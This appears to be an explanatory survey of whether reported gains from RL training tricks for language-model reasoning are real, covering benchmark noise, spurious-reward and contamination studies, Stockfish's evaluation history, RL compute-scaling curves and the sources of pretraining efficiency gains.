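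*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports numbers that can be used to separate the error due to random seeds from the error due to the choice of problems. One small model in the study averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across seeds. The total error for that score is 8.3 points, so about 6.7 points must come from the choice of problems ($\sqrt{8.3^2 - 4.8^2}$). Averaging ten seeds reduces the total only to 6.9. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because both are tested on the same problems and a hard problem tends to be hard for both. But if a trick helps with geometry and not algebra, the measured gain still depends on how much geometry the contest included. On a test with 500 problems, the same calculation gives an error of about 2 points.

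Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each to see how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to training. They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across random seeds. The upper end looks too high, since the standard deviations in their final results are mostly between 2 and 9 points on AIME. Fifteen points is more plausibly the gap between a model's best and worst runs. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. Changing the *temperature*, which sets how randomly the model picks its words, changed scores by up to 15 points. One model scored 22.2% with one test program and 17.7% with another, while a second model scored 26.6% with both.

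All of this variation comes from testing finished models. Nobody retrained the models with a new seed, which would add more variation.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published models using the same type of rented processor and the same software. They chose the best sampling settings for each model and averaged results over ten seeds on the small tests and three on the large ones. The results below are for models that other teams made by applying RL to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. This is a *distilled* model, meaning its developers trained it to imitate the written reasoning of a much larger one.

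| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

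The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but almost none of this remained when the models were re-tested. Hochlehnert and colleagues go further, saying that the improvements from recent methods all lie within the variation of the starting model. This compares averages over ten runs with the spread of single runs, which is a very strict standard. The random error in a difference between two ten-run averages is only 2 to 3 points here, so FastCuRL's gain of 7.6 points and DeepScaleR's of 8.3 are probably real on those 30 problems. On the 2025 contest, DeepScaleR kept nearly all of its gain and FastCuRL kept about 5 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues themselves single out DeepScaleR as the one robust improvement in this group.

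RL did more for models that had only been pretrained. It raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, depending on the recipe. One recipe, LIMR, also raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 20.7% to 30.7%, but its score on the next year's problems, AIME 2025, fell slightly, to 7.8%. The AIME 2024 gain therefore probably didn't reflect an improvement in general mathematical ability.

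### Tricks that work for some models

Noise can't explain all the conflicting advice. Liu and colleagues tested the tricks one at a time in a single software framework, so that differences in set-up would not affect the results. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in a *base* version, which had only been pretrained, and an *aligned* version, which had also been post-trained. They trained on 5,000 easy, medium or hard problems and tested on six sets of mathematics problems.

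| Trick | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the standard deviation | Easy training problems | Hard problems, where it made little difference |
| Clip higher | Aligned models | Base models, where it did little or lowered scores |
| Weighting every token equally | Base models | Aligned models, which mostly did better with equal weight per answer |
| Filtering out cut-off answers | A limit of 8,000 tokens | A limit of 20,000 tokens |

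Problem difficulty explains the results for normalisation. On easy problems the model soon gets nearly everything right, so the rewards hardly vary and their standard deviation is close to zero. Dividing by it inflates the updates and makes training unstable. On hard problems the rewards stay varied, so dividing makes little difference. The two papers that disagree about the standard deviation could therefore both be right about their own data.

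The best limit for clip higher varies between models, which the table doesn't show. Most people copy the limit of 1.28 from DAPO. Among the aligned models, the larger one did best at that setting, but the smaller one kept improving up to 1.32, the highest value Liu and colleagues tried. They also found that a limit of 1.2 mostly held back words like "therefore", "if" and "but", which often start a new line of reasoning, while 1.28 mostly affected words like "is" and "the".

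They then combined the two tricks that had worked best for base models. Their recipe, Lite PPO, subtracts the group's mean reward, divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and weights every token equally. It beat GRPO and DAPO, although DAPO uses five tricks. On the smaller base model, the other two methods peaked and then collapsed while Lite PPO kept improving.

This is decent evidence that DAPO's extra parts were unnecessary for these models. It is weaker evidence that Lite PPO is a better algorithm, because Liu and colleagues picked its two tricks using the same models and tests they then used to compare it with other algorithms. They report no comparison of Lite PPO with those algorithms on aligned models, and their published settings list a single seed. They also warn that their conclusions may not hold for other model families.

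### A recipe with one trick

A study by He and colleagues tested whether a small model needs the elaborate training recipes. They started from the same distilled model as Hochlehnert and colleagues and trained it in a single stage, using ordinary GRPO with fixed settings. Training took 4,380 steps, or about 15 days on 32 processors. The model's average score on nine mathematics tests rose from 37.65% to 54.87%. A model trained from the same starting point with ProRL-V2, a nine-stage pipeline, reached 53.08%, and He and colleagues estimate that its training used twice as much compute.

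The lead of 1.8 points is small. About a third of it comes from one contest, BRUMO 2025, and each recipe's result comes from a single training run. When He and colleagues applied their recipe to a second model, it beat the best rival by only half a point, 64.32% to 63.81%. But even a tie would support their argument, because if one plain stage does as well as nine elaborate ones, the extra stages weren't necessary for that score.

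The compute estimate is less certain than the scores. It counts every answer at the maximum length and assumes that ProRL-V2's filtering discarded half of the sampled answers. If the filtering discarded none, the two budgets would be about equal.

More surprisingly, adding tricks back to the plain recipe lowered the model's score. The model reached 55% on AIME 2024 with the plain recipe, but levelled off at 50% with a length penalty and at 45% with both the penalty and a more forgiving answer checker. The penalty seems to have made the model settle too early on one way of answering. *Entropy*, which measures how varied the model's choices are, fell to 0.5–0.6, compared with 1.2–1.4 in the plain run. The penalty was also unnecessary, because the plain model shortened its answers by itself, from about 8,000 tokens to 4,000–5,000.

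Five points on AIME is one and a half problems, so the exact sizes of these losses are uncertain, but the drop in entropy is unlikely to be noise. He and colleagues also never tested the forgiving checker without the length penalty, so they can't measure how the two interact. The checker might be harmless or even useful alone. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which a similar repair helped. A second model rechecked answers that a strict checker had rejected, and the trained model's score rose from 51.82% to 54.46%.

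JustRL does use a trick, clip higher, which He and colleagues regard as part of the baseline. Liu and colleagues found that clip higher helps models that have already been through post-training, as both of JustRL's starting models had. So the recipe may work partly because it keeps the one trick that suits its models. He and colleagues are open about most of this. They tested only two additions, and only on mathematics with 1.5-billion-parameter models, and they say they cannot isolate which part of their set-up matters.

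JustRL suggests that RL can do more for this distilled model than the earlier re-test indicated in April 2025. It raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 29.9% to 52.6%, a gain far outside the noise. JustRL trained on about 9 million sampled answers, while DeepScaleR, the best of the earlier attempts, trained on about 1.8 million, so some of the early recipes may have stopped too soon. Finding out which tricks would still matter in a long run requires curves fitted over much more compute.

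### Rewards that should teach nothing

A large gain that holds up across many seeds may still have little to do with the reward credited for it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and replaced the correct reward with worse and worse substitutes. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
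|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip produced nearly three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, even though a coin flip contains no information about mathematics. The effect mostly failed to appear in other model families. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the coin flip or got worse. The effect was also much weaker on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models. The substitute rewards changed scores on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

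Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, which it can't run. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0% of the time. Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more. This probably explains part of the gain, but can't easily explain all of it. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, going from 65% to 90% code would have added about 8 points, and going to 100% would have added less than 12, whereas training with the coin-flip reward added 21.

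Part of the remaining gain may come from a low starting score. In a blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reports that a prompt unrelated to mathematics raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the untrained model at 64.3%, about 15 points above the starting score in *Spurious Rewards*. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the test's chat format.

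Wu and colleagues attribute most of the effect to *contamination*, meaning that test problems were in the pretraining data. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The rates for a Llama model of similar size were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero. These results strongly suggest that the MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data.

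They then trained the model on freshly generated arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and cubes, which it could not have seen. Correct rewards gave steady improvement, random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. These results fit the contamination account. But arithmetic is also a different kind of task from competition mathematics, and the correct reward in this experiment gave partial credit for near misses. New versions of the MATH-500 problems would have made a closer comparison.

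In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues use clipping to explain how rewards assigned by coin flip can bring out memorised answers, which contamination alone doesn't explain. With the usual limit, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4% before clipping takes effect. A token at 85% would reach the limit only at 102%, so clipping never limits its rise. This asymmetry keeps the random pushes up and down from cancelling out, leaving a small net push towards whatever the model already tends to write. For Qwen, that might be code or a memorised solution.

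Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, had already argued against this. In their runs with random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution to the update was at least 17 times smaller than the unclipped part. Scores often still rose when they repeated the training several times with clipping switched off, and some runs with clipping got worse. Results varied a lot between repeated runs, so single runs in this dispute deserve little weight. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and others, who found no consistent improvement from random rewards and blamed quirks of the algorithm and the tests.

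They explain the gains by arguing that random rewards help strong models but not weak ones. A distilled Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards, though without clipping its training broke down at around step 150. A smaller Qwen-Math model, which may be just as contaminated, did not gain as much. They conclude that contamination does not cause the gains. The Llama result only weakly supports this, because they also say that the models it was built from show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

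The theory has a gap as well. Chen and colleagues define the *damage* from random rewards as the credit that correct answers should have received minus the credit they did receive. If $n$ of $G$ answers are correct, the average damage is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

This is exactly the credit that correct answers would get from a perfect reward, so on average, random rewards give correct answers no net credit, whether the model is strong or weak. A strong model has less credit to lose, which may explain why its training is steadier, but it's less clear why its score should go up.

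*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the network's internals and identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of the paper's conclusion. Gupta and Joshi regard the cause as an open question. Contamination seems to be the best-supported cause so far, but clipping, prompts and model strength may each contribute.

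Rewarding answers by coin flip is a useful control for testing a training trick. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a new reward that adds 20 points on MATH-500 does no better than this random reward, and rewarding correct answers raised the score only 7.7 points more than the coin flip did. Earlier work on other models offers little help, since Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

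JustRL's main model also descends from Qwen2.5-Math, but four of its nine tests were 2025 contests held after Qwen2.5-Math came out. Its average rose from 19.9% to 34.8% on those four and from 51.8% to 70.9% on the five older tests. Memorised problems might explain some of the difference between the two gains, but not the 15-point gain on the new contests.

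## Do the gains last as models and compute grow?

A trick can pass every re-test on a small model and still not help a company that trains with a hundred times as much compute. Many AI researchers expect most hand-made improvements to stop helping as compute grows, largely because of a short essay from 2019.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He attributes this mainly to the falling cost of computing. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the computer they have now, and on a fixed computer, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to do better. But soon after a typical project ends, far more computing power is available, and a simpler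 method that can use it outperforms the one built on human knowledge.

In 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

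Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but argues that its benefits then level off and that it even holds back progress, partly because it makes methods more complicated and less able to use extra compute. If the same is true of patches, even real gains will shrink as compute grows, and some patches will eventually do harm. The argument applies only loosely, since Sutton was writing about whole research programmes and a patch may be one term in a reward. RL with checkable answers is the sort of general method he favours, while a length penalty is closer to what he warns against, because it builds in someone's opinion of how long good reasoning should be.

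The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. People designed the first stage of the networks that took over computer vision around the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thinks that making a network learn this from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation. He also describes a network that read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red. Developers could collect more labelled pictures until the network learned this too, but then the human knowledge would be in the labels. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) attributes a similar view to the computer scientist Shimon Whiteson.

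The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sutton lists convolution, the design Brooks has in mind, among the few things that modern vision systems kept. Its assumptions hold for every picture and it leaves the network to learn what to look for, so more data doesn't make it obsolete. A rule about which edges matter is much more likely to become obsolete as data grows.

*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) adds that Sutton's examples all have a clear measure of success. A chess program can't win by exploiting a vague definition of winning. Optimising a chatbot further against a poor measure makes it worse, as OpenAI found with its thumbs-up reward. The essay also gives the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample to Sutton's argument.

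### Twenty Elo points that became two

The chess program Stockfish picks a move by searching through possible continuations and scoring the resulting positions. Until 2020, the scores came from the *classical evaluation*, a formula in which experts had written chess concepts by hand as a large collection of reasoning heuristics. The developers tested and tuned it on Fishtest, a system that plays the new version of the program against the old one.

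Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains how the system decides when to stop. It compares two hypotheses about a change, $H_0$ that it is worth slightly less than some target and $H_1$ that it is worth slightly more, and tracks

$$\text{LLR} = \ln\frac{P(\text{results so far} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{results so far} \mid H_0)}$$

The change passes if this number reaches +2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. Since $2.94 \approx \ln(0.95/0.05)$, each kind of error has about a 5% probability. The test needs few games when a change is clearly good or bad, but many when its effect is tiny.

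Fishtest's standard is lower for removing code than for adding it. Chess programmers measure strength in Elo points, where a lead of 100 means scoring about 64% against the opponent. A proposed improvement listed in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020) had to look more like a gain of 1.5 points than a loss of 0.5. A simplification listed in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20220927-0554* (2022) only had to look more like a gain of 0.25 than a loss of 1.75. It passed after 108,048 games, with 28,904 wins and 28,763 losses. A rule like this lets developers delete code that no longer helps much. DEC's programmers had no comparable way to remove rules from XCON.

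In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network that could replace the formula, which contained years of carefully tested chess knowledge. The network learned from the evaluations of millions of positions. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, it was 93 Elo points stronger than the formula over 60,000 quick games and 89 points stronger over 40,000 slower ones.

The same day, a developer wrote a patch that kept the formula for positions where one side is far ahead in pieces and used the network only in fairly balanced ones. The network was slower on most computers, and a rough answer is good enough in lopsided positions. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the patch gained 20 Elo points.

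In July 2023 the developers removed the formula altogether. According to the description of that change in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, the formula was probably the best of its kind, but it no longer mattered for the program's strength and took up about a quarter of the code. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), a blog post that reprints the full description, includes three tests of 100,000 games each, in which removing the formula lowered the program's rating by 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo points. The loss was small but almost certainly real, and the change would probably have failed the usual test for a simplification. The developers accepted the change anyway to get rid of the code.

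The patch's gain was real in 2020, but about nine tenths of it had disappeared three years later. Part of the drop may reflect changes in the meantime that had narrowed the formula's role. Fishtest could not have predicted the drop, because it measures only how a change affects the program at the time of the test. The developers also expected the remaining two points to shrink further when the program has more computing time, as Sutton would predict.

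Replacing the formula also made other patches out of date. Two days after the network arrived, a developer wrote in a change that the search was "really far from optimal state" (reproduced in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20200808-0635*, 2020). The search settings had suited the old evaluation, so developers had to retune them.

The idea behind the 2020 patch lasted longer than its code. According to Stockfish's release notes, version 16.1, the first official release without the formula, has a second neural network that quickly evaluates positions that are easily decided. The formula used to do this. The useful part of the patch was the decision to spend less effort on easy positions, so a developer who tested only the formula would have concluded that the patch was nearly worthless.

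Stockfish is a weaker counterexample to Sutton's argument than *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* suggests. The essay points out that Stockfish beats Leela, which taught itself chess and has a network hundreds of times larger. But Stockfish uses a small network so that it can search more positions, over 500 million per second on the best hardware, and search is one of the two general methods Sutton recommends. Its networks now also train on over 100 billion positions that Leela has evaluated.

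Some evidence also supports Brooks. The 2026 release notes for Stockfish 18 report a gain of up to 46 Elo points over version 17 and credit part of it to new inputs, chosen by people, that encode which pieces are under threat. It is unclear whether these inputs will last as long as convolution has or be dropped as the formula was.

### Speed and ceilings

Post-training has no Fishtest, and nobody can play 100,000 games to compare two ways of training a language model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, propose fitting a curve to the early part of a training run and using it to predict the rest:

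$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent so far, in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). $R_C$ is the model's average reward at that point on problems held out of training, which is the share of attempts that are right. $R_0$ is the starting score, and $A$ is the performance ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. The exponent $B$ sets how steeply the score rises around that point. A patch that improves only compute efficiency changes $B$ or $C_{\text{mid}}$ but not $A$.

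Suppose a model starts at 0.2, $B$ is 1, and compute is in thousands of GPU-hours. A plain method has a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint of 4. A patch lowers the midpoint to 2 but lowers the ceiling to 0.52. The last column shows a second patch that halves the midpoint without changing the ceiling.

| Compute (thousand GPU-hours) | Plain method | Patch with a lower ceiling | Patch that only adds speed |
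|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.360 | 0.400 |
| 6 | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.520 | 0.484 | 0.556 |
| 100 | 0.585 | 0.514 | 0.592 |

The first patch beats the plain method at 2,000 GPU-hours, ties with it at 6,000 and falls behind at 16,000, by which point the plain method has reached a score that the patched one can never exceed. A researcher with only 2,000 GPU-hours would publish the patch in good faith, and a company that used it in a long training run would get a worse model than without it.

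The second patch is harder to judge because its gain shrinks when measured in points but not when measured as the share of compute saved. Its lead over the plain method falls from 6.7 points at 2,000 GPU-hours to 0.8 points at 100,000, so an ablation at the end of a long run would show almost no effect. But the patch still reaches any given score with half the compute the plain method needs.

This crossover happens in real training runs. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to train three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, varying how many answers the model writes per problem (the $G$ in GRPO). Scores rose quickly and then levelled off when the model wrote few answers, but rose more slowly and for longer when it wrote more, so the best number of answers grew with the amount of compute. On an easy set of problems, it stopped growing at about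 512, far above the usual 8 or 16.

They also found that, on easy problems, training worked best with a penalty for drifting from the original model and a bonus for varied answers. Without these two terms, the model settled on one kind of answer too early. On hard problems, the same terms made training unstable, and the model did better without them. A developer who moves on to harder problems as a model improves might therefore have to remove a patch that helped earlier.

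### What 400,000 GPU-hours showed

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They started with an algorithm much like GRPO, with clip higher added, and changed one component at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran leave-one-out tests, returning one component at a time to its original setting in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

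The fitted curves predicted the results of longer runs well. For the largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 0.645. They continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the score levelled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual curve for pretraining, would have predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data. Three separate runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so they treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

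Most of the tricks that earlier papers disagreed about affected how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling. The three ways of normalising advantages gave similar results. In the leave-one-out tests, no change moved the ceiling by more than the margin of error, including changes to the normalisation, the averaging of the loss and the filtering of problems. ScaleRL came out slightly ahead mainly because it was faster. Replacing its method of cutting off long answers with a length penalty did not help, which agrees with what He and colleagues found in JustRL.

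Few of the tricks did lasting harm, but many published gains should shrink in longer runs, like the second patch's gain in the example.

The *loss type* was one of the exceptions when Khatri and colleagues tested it alone. GRPO and DAPO drop a token in a good answer from the update once its probability ratio passes the clipping limit. CISPO, an alternative from the company MiniMax, limits such a token's weight but keeps it in the update. GSPO, also an alternative, computes one ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token. CISPO and GSPO both had much higher ceilings than DAPO. GSPO runs sometimes collapsed partway through, so ScaleRL uses CISPO.

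For DAPO, the ceiling also depended on the exact clipping limit, rising and then falling as the limit increased. The model-specific results that Liu and colleagues found for clip higher may therefore matter in long runs too. With CISPO the exact limit hardly mattered, which helps anyone who can't search for the best value.

Some of the biggest changes to the ceiling came from settings that simply let the model use more compute:

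| Setting | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Longer answers (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches (2,048 answers instead of 768) | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

A short test can be misleading. According to the fitted curves, the standard run had made half of its eventual gain by 2,542 GPU-hours, but the run with longer answers had made only about 6% of its own. Comparing them at that point would have favored the standard run, even though longer answers were the better setting.

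All of these scores are on problems from the same collection as the training data. Khatri and colleagues saw similar trends on AIME 2024, but they did not set out to measure how well the gains carry over to other kinds of tasks.

### Why a precision fix is different

One of the largest changes to the ceiling came from storing some numbers with more digits. In large-scale RL, one set of processors generates the answers and another updates the model. They run different software, so even with identical weights they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. This affects RL because GRPO clips the ratio $\rho$, which is the updating software's probability divided by the generating software's. If the generating software gives a rare token a probability of 0.8% and the updating software gives it 1.1%, the ratio is about 1.4, above the usual clipping limit. GRPO then ignores the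 token as if training had already made it much more likely, although training hasn't changed its probability.

MiniMax had traced much of the mismatch to the network's last layer, which produces token probabilities, and fixed it by computing that layer with 32-bit precision in both places. Adding this fix to Khatri and colleagues' starting algorithm raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

The precision fix is a patch that makes the computer carry out the formula the developers had already written down. It adds no assumptions about mathematics or how a model should reason. More compute can make advice such as "check the result" unnecessary, because a model may learn to check by itself or find something better, but more compute can't be relied on to correct a mismatch between two programs. Longer training also gives the errors more chances to do damage. Sutton's argument is about built-in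 knowledge, so it gives no reason to expect this kind of repair to become less useful as compute grows.

The figure of 0.61 needs some care, though. The starting algorithm became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so its ceiling of 0.52 is extrapolated from a short run. In the leave-one-out tests, removing the precision fix from ScaleRL or replacing CISPO with DAPO made little difference to the ceiling. The two patches seem to overlap, which would make each look useless when the other is present. CISPO keeps tokens that clipping would have discarded, and the precision fix stops tokens from reaching the clipping limit by mistake, so perhaps either is enough. Khatri and colleagues didn't remove both at once, which would have tested this.

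They kept both anyway, arguing that a component that looks redundant in one recipe can still prevent problems in another. That is reasonable for these two, which have a known mechanism and helped a lot when tested alone, but as a general policy it would justify keeping every component.

### Where the progress in pretraining came from

Pretraining has a longer history of small improvements to study. Ho and others (2024) estimated that better algorithms made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which changes were responsible. They measured each change by its *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model needs 10 units of compute without the change and 5 with it to predict equally well, the gain is 2×.

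They started with a small modern transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and swapped its components one at a time for older or alternative ones.

| Newer choice | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal numbers before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for updating weights | SGD, an older and simpler rule | 1.67× |
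| Rotary encoding of word positions | The 2017 encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| One schedule for changing the size of updates | Other common schedules | under 1.05× |

Together, the changes they tested gave a gain of less than 10×. They estimate that changes they didn't test, such as better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, gave less than another 10×. The published figure is more than 200× larger than these two gains multiplied together.

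The small gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a transformer with four of the older choices at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55× as efficient, but it was only 1.33× as efficient. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7×. They compare the effect to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit. The test would therefore exaggerate how much better modern engines are. Every ablation that removes one part from a finished system has this problem.

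The main result concerns what happens as compute grows. They trained networks of between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and fitted the loss, which measures prediction error, to

$$L - 1.9 = k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where 1.9 is the estimated error that no model could remove and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the one with older parts. These are so close that the combined benefit of the newer parts barely changes with scale. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, the type of network that most language models used before 2017.

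When two architectures have different scaling exponents, the advantage of the better one grows with compute. If a transformer's compute increases tenfold, an LSTM's must increase by a factor of $10^{0.093/0.067} \approx 24$ to match it, so the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4. In the experiments, that advantage was 7.9× at a high level of error and 29× at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of a large model in 2023 gives early transformers an advantage of 352× over LSTMs.

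The other change that depended on scale was a correction to advice from OpenAI. In 2020, Kaplan and others recommended using most of any extra compute to train a larger model. Under their rule, with ten times the compute, the model becomes 5.4 times larger and the training text only 1.9 times longer. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and training text should grow about equally. Later work traced the 2020 error partly to the small size of the experiments. The two rules give similar results at that size and differ only at larger scale, where Gundlach and colleagues estimate the difference at 3.7× for 2023.

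Together these two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed 3,360× improvement, measured in logarithms so that successive multipliers add up. All the smaller changes contribute a combined 2.6×. The small gains lasted in the sense that a 1.4× saving stayed at 1.4×, much as the benefit of Rabe and colleagues' spelling change stayed near 8%. They became a small part of the total as the two large gains grew.

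The reconstruction assumes that trends from tiny networks hold across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360× to anywhere between 485× and 35,860×, even when the curves still match the experiments at the low end. The 3.7× figure assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice and later the new advice, which is unclear for many models. The gain from mixture-of-experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token, is a rough 2× taken from other papers. The total leaves out gains from data and tokenisation because they are too uncertain. The 22,000× target may also be wrong, since one critic cited in the paper argues for a figure about ten times lower.

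The two large changes account for most of the progress across the range of exponents tested, which makes that finding more reliable than the estimate of total progress. The finding applies to pretraining up to 2023 and is weak evidence about the reward signals and worked examples that developers add after pretraining.

### How much of a speed-up is tuning?

Small gains in training speed are especially easy to overstate, because the old method may have been poorly tuned. Suppose a new way of updating weights really is 1.1× as efficient as the old one. If its inventor tunes it carefully but runs the old one with a poor setting that makes it use 1.4 times the compute it needs, the experiment will show a gain of 1.54×. Running more seeds won't correct the error, because the old method has the same poor setting in every run.

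The comparison between SGD and Adam shows how much this can matter. SGD applies one step size to every weight, while Adam adjusts the step for each weight according to how large its recent updates have been. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Srećković and others that found a very small gap between the two on transformers with the right settings. Researchers had long thought SGD was inherently bad for transformers. Gundlach and colleagues used settings from that study in their own test, and AdamW still had a 1.67× advantage over SGD. AdamW is a variant of Adam, and they found a negligible difference between the two.

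That advantage hardly changed with model size, so the gain seems to last, though it is smaller than people had believed. The number also doesn't account for stability. Training was noticeably less stable with SGD, and Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up SGD when each update used more than 128 pieces of text. A method that works without a long search for the right settings is valuable even if a perfectly tuned rival would match it.

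They found a clearer case of outdated advice while setting up their LSTM. A respected recipe from 2017 recommends *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training to stop it from memorising a small dataset. On their much larger dataset of web text, an LSTM with the recommended dropout reached a loss of 6.5, and one without it reached 5.9. The extra data had removed the problem that dropout was meant to solve. Following the recipe would have made the transformer look even better by comparison.

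Small improvements combined in a modest model may still carry over to a large one. Llama 4 Scout trained smoothly with ScaleRL, a collection of existing methods that Khatri and colleagues had chosen using a much smaller model. Scout passed the smaller model's best score with a sixth of the RL compute, but most of that advantage could come from Scout being a better model to begin with. Measuring how much ScaleRL adds would require training Scout with the plain recipe as well.

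They did make that comparison for one component, the 32-bit precision fix. It had made little difference to the smaller model in the full recipe, but it improved training on the larger model, Scout. A developer who had deleted the fix after the first leave-one-out test would have had to rediscover it for Scout.

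## Does training on a known weakness teach the skill or only the cases?

When developers train a model on many examples of something it does badly, it usually gets better at similar examples. It may have learned the skill or only a large number of cases. Developers can't tell which by testing it on examples that look like the training data, or by training it for longer.

### How developers target a weakness

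*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) starts from a model's mistakes. After a trial run of RL, the researchers collected 601 of the model's test solutions with wrong answers. They read 30 of these to define six types of error, and two researchers then sorted the wrong solutions by hand. About 94% fitted at least one type. Errors early in a solution typically carried through to the end, so the early steps are an obvious target for a fix.

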